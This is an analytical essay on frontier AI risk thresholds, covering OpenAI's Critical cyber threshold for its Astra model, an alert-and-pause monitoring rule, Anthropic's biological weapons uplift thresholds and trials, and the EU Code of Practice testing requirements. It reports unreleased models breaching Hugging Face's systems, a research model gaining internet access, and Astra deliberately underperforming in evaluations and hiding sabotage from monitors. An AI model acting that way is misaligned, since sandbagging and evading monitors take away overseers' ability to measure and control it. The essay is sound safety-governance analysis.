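The halt also has a loophole. Read literally, it lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, so OpenAI could end it by describing the safeguards in a document before putting them in place. Another part of the framework partly closes this gap by requiring Critical models to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development.

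### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI had earlier taken precautions before it was sure that a model had reached a risk threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. Its models' scores on one hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog claimed OpenAI had violated California's SB 53, which could mean millions of dollars in fines, but that the company said it was confident it complied.

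During testing in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines. The relevant condition was the second Critical one, which covers new attack strategies that a model devises from a general goal. The first model OpenAI rated Critical was Astra, which was not involved in the incident.

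On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It extended monitoring, increased testing of its safeguards and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

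"Cannot rule out" therefore worked as a default outcome. OpenAI imposed restrictions while the evidence was unclear, and chose ones it could lift if Astra turned out to be less capable. This was a sensible compromise between ignoring the evidence and stopping everything. Many policies implicitly treat a model as safe until someone shows that it isn't, and under such a policy staff would have carried on as before while the testers argued.

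It also went further than the framework required. OpenAI had committed to start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, and to add safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. A 10% chance that a model is Critical, for example, is too high to rule out, but few people would call it likely.

OpenAI could drop the default next time because it isn't written down. A written version would need a number. Hardly anyone can rule out a capability completely, so "cannot rule out", taken literally, could cover every strong model. OpenAI itself treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. The written default might apply once testers put the chance that a model is Critical above 5%, or once a model comes within ten points of an indicative threshold.

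A time limit would also help. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI found both that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI never called Astra Critical while considering its safeguards inadequate, so the promise to halt development never clearly applied. Some training and testing had continued in August under the stricter controls.

The early precautions may have worked, and the safeguards may have been ready by the time the evidence was in. But a company that decides when to announce a finding can also wait until the finding no longer has consequences for it. OpenAI took 25 days to resolve its doubt about Astra, and the framework set no time limit. A policy could set one by treating a model as Critical if the doubt lasts more than, say, 30 days.

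It is unclear how much of the summer's slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and noted that the framework committed it to pausing at Critical. In September, OpenAI said the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

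The next pause also followed an incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. A capability threshold is supposed to prompt action before anything goes wrong, but on this record, incidents prompted action at least as much as the threshold did.

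### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI published three main pieces of evidence for its finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Because the answers might have leaked into the training data, OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and also found two unknown flaws. Finally, in an assessment by experts, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

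The new set was an especially good step because it dealt with leaked tests, and running Sol on it let OpenAI compare Astra with a known model. It was also hard enough to show differences between strong models, unlike the public benchmark, where a score of 100% showed only that the test was too easy.

The evidence is strong, but it doesn't fully match the definition. All 20 flaws were high-severity and in one browser component, so they provide little evidence about "many" systems or "all severity levels". The expert assessments covered two more pieces of software. OpenAI did not explain in the post how much the experts guided the model, so it is unclear whether the model worked "without human intervention".

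The company also paraphrased the definition in plain language, writing that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This version is easier to meet than the original. It omits the severity levels, does not require the systems to be critical, and allows some human help, since a person could guide half the steps without guiding each one.

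OpenAI was probably right to call Astra Critical anyway. A model that can break into a hardened browser by itself is dangerous whether or not it has been shown to break into "many" other systems, and the looser reading was the more cautious one here. But the vague wording would also let a company under more commercial pressure reach the opposite conclusion from the same results. Outsiders could check a numerical cutoff, such as four out of six browsers and operating systems.

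### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a more precise rule for handling uncertainty about alerts. When automated monitoring finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

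A rule that required proof of danger would treat the same alert very differently. Suppose staff receive 100 top-priority alerts in a year, four of them real. Within 30 minutes, they establish that 68 are false and two are real. The other 30, including two real ones, remain unclear. The table compares OpenAI's rule with two alternatives.

| Rule | Pauses | Needless pauses | Real violations that continue |
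|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at once, then investigate | 100 | 96 | 0 |
| Pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alert is false (OpenAI) | 32 | 28 | 0 |
| Pause only if staff prove danger within 30 minutes | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In this example, OpenAI's rule stops two more real violations than the proof rule but causes 28 needless pauses. That is worthwhile if letting a violation continue does more than 14 times as much harm as a needless pause, which is very likely when the violation might be a model breaking into another company's systems.

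OpenAI's rule also gives staff better incentives. A researcher who wants a training run to continue has a reason to investigate quickly, because the run stops if the half hour passes without an answer. If the run stopped only once there was proof, that researcher would benefit from a slow investigation.

Pausing at once has one advantage that the table doesn't show. OpenAI's rule lets a real violation continue while the teams investigate, and the company aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags the activity. A violation could therefore last about an hour before anyone has to stop it. By November OpenAI could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the delay comes from deciding whether to give the order. For the most dangerous kinds of activity, it would be safer to pause first and investigate afterwards.

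OpenAI also doesn't say that the teams must pause, only that it "expects" them to. The rule doesn't specify which of the three teams decides if they disagree, or what they need to show before restarting. These gaps are easy to fix, and even with them this is the best operational definition in OpenAI's policies, because it has a trigger, a deadline, a default outcome and a consequence.

The monitoring's unclear scope is a bigger problem. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, but only for models of "Sol capability or higher". A fixed comparison is a good idea, as it is in OpenAI's biology threshold, but OpenAI doesn't say which capability to compare. A specialised hacking model could be more dangerous than Sol while being worse at nearly everything else.

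The new rule could fail because someone also has to judge a model's capability before the monitoring applies, and OpenAI has already got that judgment wrong. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

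This would be less likely if the rule covered every new model until tests showed that it was weaker than Sol, just as every alert counts as real until staff show that it is false. The change would require more computing power, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power of the model use it covers. OpenAI has accepted that increase for Astra, which it has monitored since 7 August whenever the model uses tools.

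### "Sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI may release a High or Critical model only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group judges this from the model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm and the effectiveness of the safeguards. AI Lab Watch objected that OpenAI generally gave no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

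The Astra release supports this. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with hacking, against 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of requests still got through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 0.83). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further safeguards behind the refusals, so the true risk may be far lower. The 8.5% figure alone can't show whether the risk is low enough, and OpenAI did not say what figure would have blocked the release.

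OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release on 3 September, also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI added that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

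Those findings affect both the capability tests and the alert rule, because a model that can underperform unnoticed could score too low on a test, and a model that evades monitoring would never set off an alert. OpenAI may have been right that better behaviour outweighed weaker monitoring. But the "sufficiently minimize" standard doesn't set a minimum for either, so OpenAI could trade one against the other however it liked.

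A vague standard is easier to defend here because Astra was the first Critical model. OpenAI also limited the danger by initially giving only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. But OpenAI's framework already contains part of a better definition. It requires staff to choose a measure for each safeguard and "an efficacy threshold", or pass mark. If OpenAI published the pass marks before testing a model, outsiders could see whether the safeguards met them.

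OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* calls this an "escape hatch", though the conditions are fairly strict. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor did, find that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI did not invoke this provision in its announcements about Astra.

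However, when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. The group could conclude that a safeguard is sufficient partly because a rival's model is already dangerous, and the public might never learn this.

*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes taking these decisions away from the company. That would help most with "sufficiently minimize", which leaves the most to judgment. OpenAI's framework allows for outside testers and expert opinions, but the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership still decide.

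### A rewrite and a shared limit

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so by 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached Critical and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was in progress. In late September, after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework that the company was working on and presented safety cases as an aspiration. No rewritten version had appeared by early December.

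OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California's law and the EU's AI Act and is separate from the promised rewrite. Until that rewrite appears, OpenAI has put its newer rules, including the 30-minute one, in blog posts, where staff and outsiders may struggle to tell which still apply.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement also needs fixing. A model meets it if, for example, it produces a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that one took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months". Anthropic's research threshold has problems too, but Anthropic does explain what doubling means in it.

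OpenAI has meanwhile proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on 22 November that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one. Log-perplexity is the average surprise at the tokens that actually come next:

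log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and a lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models' written reasoning.

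This approach could trigger extra caution before anyone knows what to test for, whereas the Critical definition covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. It also improves on counting computing power because it accounts for better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a good candidate for one such metric and quoted a METR staff member who thought it much better than computing power alone, though not clearly the right metric for pacing development.

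Differences in how models divide text into tokens make it harder to compare companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, with a total surprise of 980. One divides the document into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.98. The other divides it into 1,400 tokens and scores 0.70, which would put it inside Pachocki's window although it predicts no better. Developers could avoid this by using the same text and dividing the total by the number of characters, so the metric needs a better definition but doesn't need to be replaced.

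Perplexity also measures the base model, before the later training that teaches it to reason and use tools. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* points out that recent leaps in capability have come from this later training. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability. Perplexity makes sense as an early warning, but developers would still need to test directly for dangerous capabilities, and Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" leaves room for such tests.

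OpenAI's leaders took up the idea on 30 November and proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards at each successive threshold. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first cutoff or the evidence needed to pass the check. It adds that an agreement should name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. Legislation could assign those roles, and OpenAI has said it wants to work with Congress on mandatory safety rules based on capability.

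## Anthropic's thresholds for help with biological weapons

Testers can watch a model break into a hardened browser by itself, but making a biological weapon takes people working in a laboratory. The danger therefore depends on how much more those people can do with a model than without it, a difference researchers call uplift. Measuring uplift directly would mean giving volunteers a model and waiting to see whether they built a weapon, so all the evidence comes from proxies.

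Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one uplift threshold for known weapons, which the company calls CB-1, and one for novel weapons, CB-2. Both also cover chemical weapons. Version 3.4 defines them as follows, with most of the detail on novel weapons in footnotes.

| | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | A "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes |
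| What counts as help | The model can "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | The model can stand in for one of "a small number" of world-leading specialists, for example hundreds, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Compared with what | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| How much harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 |
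| What Anthropic will do | Maintain or improve its current protections | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats |

The current protections include security controls, exemptions for trusted users, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers.

The footnotes make the novel-weapons definition much easier to apply. Without them, readers could take "a small number" to mean anything from ten specialists to thousands. The known-weapons threshold has no such footnotes, so "significantly help" could mean raising a novice's chance of success by a tenth or multiplying it by ten. This causes little trouble for now, because Anthropic already treats its leading models as past that threshold. But anyone arguing that the safeguards were unnecessary would have no agreed amount of help to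 compare a model against.

### The May 2026 revision

Until May 2026, the novel-weapons threshold also relied on the phrase "significantly help". According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the earlier wording, a model met the threshold if it significantly helped groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

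Anthropic's threshold is now easier to meet in one respect, because damage on the scale of COVID-19 is enough. It is harder to meet in another, because a model that lets an expert team finish in half the time doesn't count if the team still has to recruit the specialist. Such a model would arguably have counted before.

Anthropic wrote on its policy page that it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". There is a decent case for this. If a shortage of specialists is the main obstacle to biological weapons, it makes sense to test whether a model can replace a specialist, which is also easier to recognise than "help". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered replacing a specialist a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that one. A model could also make a weapon more likely by speeding up all the ordinary work around the specialist.

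Mowshowitz also expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He would rather they honoured it anyway, "because that is what commitments are for". That worry is hard to dismiss here. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's own assessments showed Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the actor could not find elsewhere. That sounds much like "significantly help", yet Anthropic placed Fable 5 below the novel-weapons threshold. The model might also have fallen below the old threshold, which set a higher bar for harm. Following Bridgman's condition on shared names, Anthropic could check by applying both wordings to the same models and publishing any verdicts that differ.

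### Three kinds of evidence

Question-and-answer benchmarks are the easiest evidence to gather. Experts write questions about biology, the model answers them, and testers can repeat the exercise with every new model. The main weakness is that no human user takes part. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that benchmarks leave out hands-on skill, and that a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. A high score therefore can't show that the model helps anyone. A low score is more informative if the testers tried hard to elicit the model's abilities, because a model that gets the questions wrong probably won't be much use in a laboratory.

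In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model on a demanding task and other specialists grade the result. This suits the novel-weapons threshold because judging whether a model could replace an expert requires expertise. But qualified people are scarce, their grades are subjective, and when there is no comparison group, participants have to estimate how well they would have done without the model.

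A controlled trial provides that comparison. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, which makes the two groups similar on average in talent and experience. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely reason. Trials come closest to measuring how much the model helps, but they take months and many participants. They suit the known-weapons threshold best, because researchers can recruit 150 novices far more easily than 150 well-funded teams of PhDs.

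Anthropic drew on all three kinds of evidence in its *System card* for Claude Opus 4, a model it released in May 2025.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about four in five studied science or a related subject, so they roughly fit Anthropic's description of people with basic technical backgrounds.

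An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no laboratory protocols. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

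The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, and hardly anyone did. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
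| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

On the main outcome, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. It successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When the researchers split the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The significant result among regular attenders deserves some caution, because the researchers made many comparisons, and leaving out people who dropped out can make randomised groups less alike.

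Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance that it helped at all.

The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit wasn't larger. In one of the harder tasks, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users lost some confidence in the models, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

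### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

This trial found no significant difference between novices with and without AI, but that doesn't rule out a benefit. The main result depends on nine people, and if two more members of the AI group had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial needed a much larger sample. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

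A risk policy has to distinguish between ruling a capability in, which takes evidence that the model's effect is above the cutoff, and ruling it out, which takes evidence that the effect is below it. A single trial may do neither. If "significantly help" meant tripling novices' success on a typical task, the pooled estimate would rule that out for these models, because its range stops at 2.62. If it meant doubling their success, the same estimate would be inconclusive, because 2 lies inside the range. Anthropic's wording gives no number, so nobody can tell whether the trial ruled the capability out or was inconclusive.

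When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on the default assumption. Assuming no effect until someone has shown one, as scientists usually do, would let a small, badly run trial count in a model's favour. Anthropic chose the opposite default for Claude Opus 4. The model's *System card* records that Anthropic could not rule out the relevant uplift, so it released the model under stronger safeguards. OpenAI later chose the same default for Astra.

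Opus 4 was also one of the models in the trial, which began a month after the model's release. The results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to make its decision. This delay seriously limits the usefulness of controlled trials for release decisions and is another reason to have a default.

It also limits what the trial can show about later models. The newest models participants used were GPT-5, which became available on day 28, and Claude Opus 4.1, on day 35. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", since both the models and people's skill at using them will improve. By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The upper limit of 2.62 was estimated for novices using mid-2025 tools, and it doesn't show that a model that recommends the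 right materials would pose little risk.

The trial also tested the steps separately and left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Success in the trial would therefore not have shown that a novice could make a weapon.

### How Anthropic classified its latest models

According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic treated the model as past the known-weapons threshold but not the novel-weapons threshold. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold. Anthropic thought these weaknesses limited the model's ability to replace scarce experts.

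Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's evidence from expert exercises. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overstated how new its ideas were.

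Fifteen eight-hour days are 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16 hours that participants estimated. That is surely significant help of some kind, and it might have counted heavily under the threshold's earlier wording. Under the current wording, the low feasibility scores matter more, because a model with poor judgement can't replace a leading specialist. The verdict seems right on these results, though graders and participants estimated the time savings rather than measuring them against a comparison group.

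Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but wanted to know what score would have triggered the threshold. Without a set score, testers could keep calling each new model a modest improvement on the last. Mowshowitz also doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump before it happened, since someone may find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses.

Test scores could rise gradually even as the chance of completing a whole project jumps. Suppose a harmless research project has five steps, all of which have to succeed. With a model's help, users have a 90% chance of success at each of four steps and a 5% chance at the last, so the whole project succeeds about 3% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.03). If a better model, or a clever user, raises the chance at the last step to 50%, the project succeeds about 33% of the time. The average score across the steps rises only from 73% to 82%, but the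 project's chance of success grows tenfold. Testers would be more likely to notice this jump if they tracked the weakest step separately and tested it again after release.

### The cost of precaution

A model's classification no longer determines which safeguards it gets. Anthropic placed Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 below the novel-weapons threshold. It gave Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards, but Opus 5 receives the biology requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. In effect, Anthropic has an extra level between its two written thresholds. This is a cautious way to handle an uncertain classification, but outsiders can't tell how Anthropic decides which models belong there.

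The case for precaution is that wrongly allowing a request could do far more harm than wrongly blocking one. A blocked researcher can use a weaker model or apply for special access, but nobody can undo a pandemic. It is also hard to tell from a request whether the user intends harm. As Anthropic points out, scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

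Anthropic's safeguards have become a greater burden on researchers as its models have advanced. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) said the company expected the safeguards on Opus 4 to block only "a very narrow set of topics". Anthropic later launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In Anthropic's tests, an August update cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%, which mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not rely on it.

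Outside measurements show how much these safeguards can vary. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of models from ten developers, using expert-written prompts. In early November, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% to about 57% of the benign prompts, which SecureBio considers suitable for everyone.

Verified access is the obvious remedy, but credentials can't be the only check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported in September that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development".

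Precaution also works only where the safeguards are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A company can vet contractors more easily than anonymous users, so the danger was probably smaller than that number suggests. Still, biologists were putting up with blocked questions for the sake of a protection that did not cover a very large number of exchanges.

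A precautionary classification can easily become permanent, because a company that has restricted a model has little reason to pay for a trial that might show the restriction was unnecessary. Anthropic could avoid this by setting a review date for each classification and stating what evidence would justify lifting it, such as a trial large enough to rule out a doubling of novices' success.

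## What counts as adequate testing under the EU Code of Practice

Review dates and rules about evidence can also cause problems, as Anthropic found when it checked its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 it reported four ways it had fallen short of the policy's testing requirements.

| What happened | Was unclear wording to blame? | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month interval had ended | Yes. The policy defined the interval ambiguously | The new policy clarified the definition and extended the interval to six months |
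| It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without revising the policy | Yes. On one reading, the policy required a revision | The new policy removed the ambiguity |
| Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques | No | Anthropic began to track such gaps systematically |
| It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish a sixfold "scaling buffer" | No. The number was clear, but Anthropic had no reliable way to measure it | The new policy acknowledged this |

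The two failures of wording did little harm. Anthropic says that the three extra days gave staff time to improve their elicitation, and that the new autonomy tasks were a stronger test than the placeholders.

The missing techniques could have mattered much more. Anthropic's examples were chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and testers count the best one. A model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). An attacker who can tell which attempt worked benefits from all ten, so a single-attempt test would make the model look much safer than it is. Anthropic thought it was unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

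The scaling buffer was supposed to provide early warning, while a model still needed about six times more effective computing power to become dangerous. To check this, testers must know how fast scores rise with computing power. Suppose a model scores 30% and would be dangerous at 60%. If each doubling of computing power adds 10 points, the model is three doublings from danger, an eightfold increase, so it has not yet entered the buffer. If each doubling adds 15 points, it is only two doublings away, a fourfold increase, and is already inside the buffer. Anthropic could not confidently predict how fast scores would rise, so it relied on observation and rough estimates.

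Anthropic concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better compliance tracking. Both lessons are reasonable, but the exact deadline revealed a harmless delay, while the more worrying lapse involved elicitation, where the right techniques keep changing and any fixed list soon becomes incomplete. The EU faced the same difficulty in describing adequate testing for a whole industry.

### What the Code requires

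The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk, a category that depends partly on training compute. Outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting. In a statement collected in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter for "only about 5-15 providers". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

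Each signatory writes its own risk policy, called a Framework, and commits to following it. Throughout a model's life, the signatory runs lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, at trigger points it has chosen and justified. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute or a widening of user access. Before putting the model on the market, the signatory must also complete a full assessment: it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

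To decide what is acceptable, a signatory sorts capabilities into risk tiers and describes the safeguards each tier would require. For each risk, at least one tier must be beyond what the model can do now, so that the company plans for that tier before a model reaches it. Under the Code, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and state its assumptions. Anthropic's November determination relied on a similar forecast, which outsiders could not check. The Code also gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of the Framework, though the public may not get one.

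The company must also leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, improvements after the test and users who find ways around the safeguards. The Code doesn't say how large the margin must be. Signatories therefore avoid the kind of measurement on which Anthropic's sixfold buffer failed, but a company could stop either five or twenty points short of a tier and call the margin appropriate.

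The Code sets a sensible minimum for elicitation. Testers must try at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model, and give the model the kinds of tools it will have in ordinary use. A company that expects attackers to make ten attempts therefore can't test with only one. Testers also have to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms, which is much harder when the model can underperform without being detected, as OpenAI found Astra could.

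Testing teams must have adequate time and access. The Code treats 20 working days as a sign of adequate time for most risks and methods. That is ample for a benchmark, but it would have covered only about half of the 39 sessions in the trial with biology novices. Access includes, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because testers learn little from refusals about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

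Independent external evaluators must also test the model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory may skip this only if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the Code, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The first exception saves effort on minor updates, but it relies partly on benchmark scores, which can miss large differences between models. Two models may score the same on a biology quiz even though one is far better at helping a confused novice. The second exception is necessary while qualified evaluators are scarce. The signatory has to search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and if it finds no one, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

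Finally, the company must repeat the full assessment if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Suppose it tests a model that can only write text and later lets it run programs. The old tests didn't cover running programs, so the company must finish a new assessment before offering the change to customers. It can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate.

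The table separates the Code's numbers from the terms that someone still has to interpret.

| Subject | Number | Term left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release | "State-of-the-art" |
| Sharing it with the AI Office | Within five business days | None |
| Reviewing it | At least every 12 months | Whether something has "materially undermined" it sooner |
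| Risk tiers | At least one that the model has not reached | How capable a model must be to reach each tier |
| Safety margin | None | "Appropriate" |
| Elicitation | None | "State-of-the-art" |
| Testers' time | 20 working days, as an indication | "Adequate" |
| External evaluators | A public call of 20 working days, as an example | "Adequately qualified", "similarly safe" |
| Reporting again on the most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions | Whether an exception applies |

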